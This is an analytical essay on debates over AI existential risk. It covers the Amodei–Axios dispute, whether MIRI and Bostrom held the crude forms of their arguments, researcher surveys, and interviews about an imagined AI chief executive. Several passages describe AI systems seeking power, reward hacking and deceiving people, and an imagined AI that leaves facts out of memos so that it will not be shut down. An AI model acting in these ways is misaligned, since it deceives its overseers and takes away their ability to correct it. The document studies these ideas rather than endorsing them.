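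Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed this (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, on which his views were mixed. Axios stood by its story.

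Amodei's denial answers the headline but not quite the whole story, because he was speaking for himself and Mills had also reported what some of his employees think. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his previous remarks. His distinction between governing and completing a task answers most of them. It is a weaker answer to his remark about AI systems distributing an economy's resources, which sounds a lot like governing, although he had offered that only as a possibility.

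Amodei in turn shortened his rivals' position. He accused unnamed AI executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He may be right about the products, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. But at least one rival, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had offered more than a slogan. In September he had warned the United Nations Security Council about systems that make decisions people no longer understand, and had argued for international oversight. Castro notes that Altman, too, had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

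Both men reject the same thing in the same words, while their companies sell systems that do more and more of people's work. The critics' worry about a slippery slope still applies. AI could come to govern without anyone voting for it if people hand over medical decisions, then weapons, then research, each for a good reason. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task would answer the critics only if people could still maintain it after handing most tasks to AI.

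## Did the people who made the arguments ever hold the crude versions?

Critics who ridicule an argument about AI risk often hear that nobody ever made the claim they are ridiculing. Anyone can check whether that's true, because the people who made the arguments wrote a great deal and most of it is still online.

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about whether early writers predicted that AI would misunderstand people. In the crude version of the argument, someone asks a superintelligent machine for something harmless, and the machine takes the words so literally that everyone dies. Chatbots are now good at working out what people mean, which would seriously weaken the argument if it depended on AI misunderstanding them.

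### Wishes that go wrong

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its center. The building explodes and throws her out. The pump also has a button to press if you regret the result, and the pump avoids any future in which you press it. A burning beam flattens you before you can reach the button.

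The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. The story is about how much a wish would have to include before it was safe to grant. You want your mother alive and unhurt, and you have many other conditions that you would think of only after something had gone wrong.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives similar examples of what it calls "perverse instantiation". Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, explains the term as an AI doing what you ask in a destructive way that you didn't foresee. An AI told to make people smile might freeze their facial muscles into a permanent grin. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, adds that people naturally picture the AI telling jokes because human biases filter out the other methods. Bostrom then tries a better goal, "make us happy", and the AI puts electrodes in people's brains,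 or copies their minds onto a computer and replays one blissful minute forever.

Pinker took this kind of example to be about a stupid AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through simple misunderstandings. He argued that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

Bostrom had already considered this objection. Right after the happiness example, he imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligent AI must know what people meant. He answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. As a reply to Bostrom, the objection attacks a straw man, unless Pinker meant to deny the orthogonality thesis.

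Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had given a fuller answer in 2013. He was replying to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had made Pinker's point earlier. Loosemore said that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to know which end of a gun to point at its enemy. Bensinger's slogan in reply was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He distinguished the simple system that people first program from the superintelligence it later becomes. The superintelligence would know exactly what its makers had wanted, but they had to write its goal before it knew, when there was "no ghost in the machine" to work out what they meant. By the time it understood, it would already have a goal and no reason to replace it.

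Yudkowsky held the same view. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant explains that the AI in Yudkowsky's example would listen to people's protests about the dopamine drip and understand that its programmers now thought the goal was a mistake, but would pursue it anyway.

### Did language models refute anything?

By 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong. MIRI's staff replied that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

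Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted that reply and asked readers, above all, not to read his post as saying that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. But he claimed that MIRI had worried both about producing something that could tell people how good or bad any outcome was and about making an AI pursue the good outcomes. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't accomplish the first task, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 nearly does, because anyone can ask it about an outcome and get an answer about as good as an ordinary person's. He therefore thought MIRI should regard alignment as easier than it had believed.

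Barnett found good evidence that MIRI had worried about both. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

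Bostrom's book also supports Barnett. Bostrom pointed out that "computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives", so programmers would have to define happiness down to mathematical operations. The machine he describes does come to understand happiness, but too late for its programmers to use that understanding.

Yudkowsky answered that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's picture of the world, and that MIRI had "always in every instance" been talking about preferences. Soares likewise recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. They are right that preferences were the main worry, but "always" is hard to reconcile with the broom example or with MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. The agenda did warn that understanding people's intentions would not be enough, since people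 understand what sex evolved for and use contraceptives anyway. But it also treated writing those intentions down as a separate problem, calling it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It suggested that an AI might instead learn values from examples, as image systems learn to recognise cats. Language models came to know about human values in roughly this way.

People at MIRI also misjudged when AI would understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If AI came to understand English only shortly before it could take over, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make it safe. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

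The texts therefore support a position between the two sides. The early writers predicted that it would be very hard to get human values into a usable form before a superintelligence existed, and GPT-4 is evidence against that prediction. But they didn't predict that a superintelligence would misunderstand people.

It is less clear how much this helps with safety. Suppose an AI judge is right about 999 plans in every 1,000. A system that searches a million plans will find about a thousand that the judge gets wrong, and if it picks the plan with the highest score, it may well pick one of those. Barnett also says that GPT-4 doesn't show that an AI cares about human values. In January 2026, Amodei listed deception, blackmail and "cheating" by hacking software environments among the things AI systems had done, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A model that hacks a test to pass it is rather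 like Bostrom's machine with the frozen smiles, and it may know what the testers wanted.

People on both sides of this dispute complained of being misread. Yudkowsky added a note to his story about wishes denying that it was a parable about AI. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post found the denial hard to believe, and said that such denials make the young Yudkowsky look like "a bad writer who attracted bad readers". A year later, Barnett thought he had been careless with his wording, because so many readers believed he was making the claim he had disowned in his first lines.

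### What was the paperclip story about?

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip story as well. They thought it was about a machine that makes far too many paperclips because its owners told it to make them. He said he had meant that people would try to give a superintelligence some sensible goal and fail. It would end up with a goal that looks random to us, and the most efficient way to satisfy it might happen to be making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

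AI researchers call it a failure of outer alignment when developers choose the wrong goal, and a failure of inner alignment when they choose a reasonable goal but the system learns a different one. A company can avoid the outer failure in the paperclip story by not asking for unlimited paperclips. Yudkowsky's version is harder to dismiss because it involves an inner failure, which a company can't avoid so easily.

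Editors of the LessWrong wiki have since renamed their entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* to fit Yudkowsky's account. The entry's edit history shows that they also changed what it said about the story's origin. An early version credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and a later one said that Yudkowsky was the first to mention it, on the Extropians mailing list.

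Yudkowsky's oldest known message about paperclips is from 11 March 2003, nearly five months before Bostrom's paper went online. In it he describes a hostile AI that has no humanlike qualities except intelligence and is "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He adds that this seems stupid to us only because of our moral make-up. This is the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky doesn't say how the machine got its goal, so the message supports neither reading. He remembers an earlier message that mentioned molecules, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

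Bostrom said in 2003 that the goal came from a mistake the programmers made in designing it. In *Superintelligence* he went further and described an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of maximising paperclip production. Yudkowsky calls this version a misunderstanding. A critic who objects that no sensible company would set such a goal is answering something Bostrom wrote, although Bostrom's case doesn't depend on anyone wanting paperclips.

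### The argument changes

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the essay "What failure looks like". He opens with the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He says failure probably won't look like this. Bostrom's book includes the surprise and the sudden advantage but not the malice, so Christiano was setting aside part of the full argument along with the caricature.

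Christiano described a slower failure and a more violent one. In the slower one, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people of something than to help them find out whether it is true. Companies and governments improve their numbers year after year while people gradually lose the ability to direct what happens. In the more violent failure, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well because that helps them gain it. Then, during a war or another crisis, many of these systems stop cooperating at once, and people can't recover control.

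Several people who took the risk seriously also criticised the older argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, said in a 2020 interview that it relied too much on the assumptions that AI would leap ahead suddenly and that developers would install a system's abilities and goals separately. Developers usually have to work on both together. A household robot that smashed the furniture to get rid of the dust would fail its first test, and its developers would have to correct its goal before anyone would want a more capable version. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, rebuilt the case in 2020 because he thought talk of maximising a fixed objective fitted machine learning badly. He started from the simpler idea that if humans build machines much more intelligent than themselves, they may become the second most powerful species on the planet.

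In 2019, Tom Adamczewski noted that the arguments had changed while many people's conclusion stayed the same. *Superintelligence* combined misaligned goals with a sudden jump in AI ability. Christiano had dropped the jump from his argument, and others were now worried about war or deliberate misuse, which don't require misaligned AI. Adamczewski wanted people to say which argument had actually convinced them. This was a fair request, because new arguments for an old conclusion may mean either that the conclusion is well supported or that people don't want to give it up.

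The change went well beyond these writers. In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey about how an AI catastrophe might happen. In the first scenario, named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had come to think this scenario less likely. Because they had to assume that a catastrophe happened, some may just have come to think other scenarios more likely. Even so, the typical respondent gave about a 50 per cent chance that a catastrophe would involve misaligned AI gaining control, suddenly or gradually.

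So it matters when a critic was writing. When Etzioni replied to Bostrom in 2016, the sudden takeover was the best-known form of the argument and was reasonable to attack. A critic who refutes only that version today has not answered Christiano's.

### "Everyone dies"

But some of the most prominent pessimists never abandoned the sudden takeover scenario. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about a single AI system that escapes from its developers and eventually kills everybody. They present the story as one way people could lose, and say the real course of events would be hard to predict.

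Yudkowsky and Soares give a different account of where bad goals come from than the stories of the wishes and the broom. Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without writing a goal into it, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to something grown. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but people ended up with a taste for sweetness and invented sucralose, which has almost no food value. In the same way, they argue, an AI system trained to be helpful would end up wanting various things only loosely connected with helping. Christiano has objected that developers are more like animal breeders than like evolution, and that people carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly.

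In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. This is far stronger than the full argument's claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The book's title is a blunt but fair summary of their view. A critic who accuses them of overconfidence is responding to what they actually claim.

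### Amodei on the pessimists

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The warnings are still serious, since Amodei thinks powerful AI could take over the world if it chose to. But he also wants to separate himself from "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

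Amodei first describes the pessimists' argument fairly. Developers train an AI system on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The system learns this as a general lesson, applies it to the real world and takes control from people. This is a version of instrumental convergence for systems that learn by training. Amodei then says that pessimists mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof", and that they assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his experience, models are much stranger than that, because they pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text.

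In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the remark about a single goal a clear straw man. He quotes MIRI calling it a common misconception. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers used a machine with one goal only because it is easier to explain, and that a machine with a hundred different goals would be just as dangerous.

To illustrate his point, suppose an AI has 1,000 grams of steel, each paperclip or staple takes one gram, and the AI values a paperclip at 2 points and a staple at 1. It will make 1,000 paperclips and no staples. If instead each additional paperclip or staple adds less to the score than the last, so that the score is twice the square root of the number of paperclips plus the square root of the number of staples, the best plan is 800 paperclips and 200 staples, which still leaves no steel for people.

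Yudkowsky is right that adding goals doesn't make the machine safe. But the calculation gives Amodei's view a little support, because in the first case a machine with two goals behaves exactly as if it had one. The calculation also assumes that the machine compares every possible use of the steel and chooses the best, and Amodei mainly doubts that assumption. He thinks training can teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that power would be useful.

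Mowshowitz denies that the argument makes the assumption Amodei attributes to the pessimists. He says a system with strict rules or an ideal of good character would also see that power is worth having. But he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to get over its psychological complexity and act more or less optimally, which is close to the same assumption, except that he presents it as a conclusion. Amodei is wrong to call the assumption hidden, since Omohundro openly argued for something like it in 2008.

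Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, discussed Amodei's essay on Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, in which one segment is called "The 'Inevitability' Strawman". Whether that title is fair depends on what is supposed to be inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think doom is inevitable, since they wrote their book to persuade people to stop building superintelligence. But Amodei also says that many pessimists think training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power or deceive people. That is much closer to the book's position, if one adds the condition that the AI is built with current techniques.

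Stewart also complains that Amodei never names the people he is criticising. Amodei does blame "sensationalistic social media accounts" for the worst of the alarm in 2023 and 2024, and some of them may well have said what he reports, but nobody can check without names. Mowshowitz finds it ironic that the head of a company called Anthropic, who opens his essay with a scene from a film about aliens, complains that other people sound like religion or science fiction. Mowshowitz also attributes the backlash against AI safety mainly to a coordinated effort by "power and economic interests", which moves the discussion from arguments to motives just as Amodei's label does.

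Amodei goes on to defend a "more moderate" version of the argument, which is that AI systems behave in strange ways nobody intended, and that some of those behaviours will be persistent and some will be destructive. For example, an AI that has read many stories about robot rebellions might imitate them. An AI might also decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players, or that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. Out of context, these examples would be at least as easy to ridicule as the paperclip example.

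### Straw men and weak men

| Crude version | Did leading proponents hold it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would misunderstand what people want | No: Bostrom and Bensinger both denied it | Straw man |
| AI would carry out a badly stated goal to the letter | Yes: Soares called Mickey's broom "pretty realistic" | Weak man |
| Somebody gives a factory AI the goal of making paperclips | Yes, as an illustration: Bostrom in 2014 | Weak man |
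| A single system takes over suddenly | Yes: Bostrom, and still Yudkowsky and Soares | Weak man, if a critic stops there |
| AI would have a single narrow goal | Only to simplify examples, though many expected it to act like a consistent maximiser | Partly a straw man |
| Doom is inevitable whatever people do | No: Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop | Straw man |

Only two of the six crude versions are plainly straw men. In three cases a leading proponent did say roughly what critics attack, usually in an example meant to make the argument easier to follow. These six were the most debated, so the proportion might differ in a wider sample. Still, the reply "nobody ever claimed that" is often wrong, and a critic who knows only the broom or the paperclip factory may have learned it from proponents.

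## How much do AI researchers worry, according to surveys?

Two large surveys give different impressions of how much AI researchers worry. In a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction or something about as bad. In a survey by University College London (UCL), only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk, which covers the same outcomes, as their greatest worry about AI. The numbers are close, but they can't be compared directly because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. People can quote the AI Impacts survey to make researchers look frightened or the UCL survey to make them look calm.

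### A 5 per cent chance

The AI Impacts figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part. They reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent.

For one question, all respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist one day. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

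Each person also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second was about the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added the words "within the next 100 years" to the first.

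| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

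The median is the middle answer, so half the respondents gave that figure or more. In the table, the median for extinction caused by losing control of AI is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of those routes and can't be more likely than all of them combined. The two questions went to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should give roughly consistent answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

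Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or for probabilities. Those asked to name the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing put it 17 years away on average. For those asked to give its probability for particular years, the average was 34 years.

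Most researchers probably haven't worked out a probability of extinction before they are asked, and their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. But the median was 5 per cent in three of the four versions of the question and 10 per cent in the other, and it was also 5 per cent in 2016, when AI Impacts first asked about extremely bad outcomes. Those results would be unlikely if the field thought the idea was nonsense.

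### Did the questions produce the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already worry about existential risk. He also pointed out that to answer some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

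He is right about the question that all respondents were asked. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. The researcher's overall probability of that outcome is 2.5 per cent, but the survey records 5 per cent. However, the three extinction questions don't assume that such machines will exist, and their medians were no lower.

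Slanted questions could also skew the results by driving away people who find the subject silly. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. In the worst case she considers, the 5 per cent who left were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5 per cent, the same as the reported median.

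This deals with people who started the survey and gave up, but 85 per cent of those invited never answered anything. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most had no obvious reason to expect questions about extinction. Some critics stay away on purpose. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Twelve did, and two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent possible effects of such research, for example long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is.

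Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They also gave a median of 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

The same result could also support Dietterich. If people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may not mean much. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in that form, their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that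 AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who are worried also have more reason to think about the subject.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The UCL team put this question to researchers in June and July 2024 and let them answer in their own words (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, and offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The analysis uses responses from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited.

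Of those, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, using up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control came to 4.0 per cent, and existential risk to 3.4.

Existential risk was a minority worry, but it looks rarer than it was because the team put some similar worries in other categories. "Disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) includes someone who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which is close to the gradual loss of influence that some risk arguments describe. "Safety" (1.6 per cent) includes someone who thought people weren't ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most things. Adding these two categories and "advanced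 AI" (2.0 per cent) to existential risk and alignment gives 12 per cent. This is an upper limit, because one answer may count in several categories, and it includes a respondent who wrote only that AGI was "the most interesting one". Worries about how people use AI were also spread over several categories, and nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of them.

One researcher, whose answer was in the malicious use category, was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", giving HAL 9000 and Skynet as examples, but worried about people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit. This single free-text answer isn't enough to tell whether the researcher knows the argument about goals and power and thinks it fails, or rejected the film version without encountering any other.

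Others worried most about public misunderstanding of AI (5.4 per cent) or hype (5.1 per cent), and both ranked above existential risk. One person complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

The team also asked whether AGI was inevitable, and 51 per cent thought so. Only 5 per cent of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, though that was more than the 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of those who disagreed. So some of those who disagreed probably reject the premise that people will build such capable systems, and they could do so whether they had heard a good or a bad version of the argument for AI risk.

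### How one person can give both answers

AI Impacts asks a hypothetical researcher who works on medical scans to divide 100 per cent among the five outcomes. She gives 25 per cent to extremely good, 40 to good, 20 to neutral, 10 to bad and 5 to extremely bad. The following summer, UCL asks what one thing worries her most about AI, and she writes "fake videos at elections". She has already seen such videos and thinks they are almost certain to do harm within a few years, whereas she thinks an extremely bad outcome is unlikely and may be decades away.

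Both of her answers are truthful. If every AI researcher were like her, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent and UCL would report that nobody named existential risk. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might still name it as the greatest worry, since nothing else would be as bad.

There is good evidence that many real respondents resemble her. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the problems by extreme concern. The two surveys therefore roughly agree on priorities. Even among the 68 per cent of AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly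 half gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one.

Still, it is a little odd to give a 5 per cent chance of extinction and worry more about fake videos, since a 5 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is, on average, 400 million deaths. Some people may worry more about what they see around them, and others may not hold the 5 per cent very firmly. Part of the 5 per cent may not be for extinction at all, because the questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

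Each survey has its own caricature. "AI researchers think there's a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" leaves out disempowerment and the wide range of answers behind the median. The UCL team caricatured its own result in an article for Responsible AI UK, a research programme. The article's title is *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, but the survey suggests that the threat isn't their *main* concern. Etzioni did something similar in 2016, when he used a question about dates as evidence that experts saw no threat.

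The teams have criticised each other's methods too. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts points out that the UCL team had a low response rate and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Both criticisms seem fair, but the results can be explained without them.

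### What respondents made of the argument

AI Impacts also showed some respondents a short summary of Russell's argument about badly stated objectives. Of these, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Ng expressed a rather similar view in the original interview where he joked about Mars.

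Respondents were more doubtful about instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with a harmless goal might still seek power. The survey listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems would have each one in 2043. The typical respondent gave every trait except "take actions to attain power" at least an even chance. Some respondents may never have heard the argument for instrumental convergence, and others may have heard it and disagreed.

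Another question asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were "due to misunderstandings of AI research", and 55 per cent of respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The same survey found a median probability of 5 per cent for something like extinction, so the field does not seem to dismiss the subject altogether. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. If so, many researchers have some worry of their own but believe that most public alarm comes from confusion, and they may assume that an alarmed colleague is confused too.

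### Old answers and newer ones

Both surveys are now dated. The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in mid-2024, and AI Impacts asked its questions in 2023. Opinions in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

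The 2023 figures are the latest that AI Impacts has published. It ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace said in reply to a July 2025 question on the Effective Altruism Forum that the results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but they were still "coming soon" three months later.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That seems a large change. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35 per cent chose a slower rate and 39 per cent a faster one. In the UCL survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were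 in favour (Tech Brew, 2025).

But these questions differ even more than the ones about extinction. Someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and be happy with the present speed. Someone who wants the frontier labs to slow down but hospitals to adopt AI faster would count as wanting a slowdown only if the question is about frontier development. The 2026 figure also combines people who would slow the work a little with people who would stop it. Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2023, but we can't measure the change by comparing 35 per cent with more than half.

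### People who work on the risk

AI safety leaders gave much higher estimates in a separate poll. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be shared, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

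Some of this gap comes from the question's wording, which covered every cause of extinction, not only AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

How the participants were chosen probably matters more. Few people make a career of preventing a disaster they don't expect, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views. The leaders certainly know the full argument better than most AI researchers do. Their high numbers could mean that the argument convinces people who study it, or that it attracts people who already find it convincing, and a single poll can't show which. Even so, on average they leaned slightly towards devoting less to the danger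 that misaligned AI takes over, though 73 per cent wanted more effort to go into preventing *people* from using AI to seize power.

### Where are the frontier labs?

These figures are weak evidence about staff at the frontier labs, because "industry" includes every company that employs AI researchers, and most of those companies are not trying to build the most capable models. Grace reports that the median estimate of the chance of something like extinction was at least 5 per cent both among respondents in industry and among those in universities. In the UCL survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 23 per cent in industry or government. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

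Lab staff could hold very unusual views without changing the survey's median. If they made up 3 per cent of the AI Impacts sample, or about 83 people, and all gave a 50 per cent chance of extinction, removing them would move the median down to the answer that is now between the 48th and 49th percentiles. Grace's calculation about drop-outs shows that this answer is still 5 per cent.

Both teams also found their respondents through published papers, so their surveys would miss anyone who works on models at a lab but doesn't publish. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as more AI research moves into companies with reasons to keep it secret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, and possibly very few of them had answered either survey.

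## Which version of the argument do doubtful researchers have in mind?

A researcher who tells a survey that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction may be rejecting the full argument or only the plot of a film, and would give the same answer in either case. To find out which, someone has to put the argument to researchers and ask what they think is wrong with it. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this in 97 interviews in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

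### The AI chief executive

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates found 92 of the interviewees by inviting randomly chosen people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. Gates guessed that fewer than one in twenty people replied to the invitations, and thought this favoured sociable people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. About two-thirds of the interviewees worked at universities and 38 were PhD students, so the interviews are evidence about the wider field, not the frontier labs.

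Gates (2022) described the method in a talk at Stanford. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, because that could have biased the sample. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, what the world might look like in fifty years, and whether AI would ever be general enough to do a job like running a company. Gates then presented two arguments, both about an imaginary AI chief executive.

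In the alignment argument, Gates tells the AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody knows how to turn instructions like these into mathematics that a system can optimise, and that may still be true when systems are far more capable. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the claim that a very intelligent system won't pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

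In the shutdown argument, people have to approve the AI's big plans and want a one-page memo about each. The AI notices that if the memo includes certain facts, people will shut it down and the plan will fail. It leaves those facts out, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct. Gates then asked about the claim that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous too.

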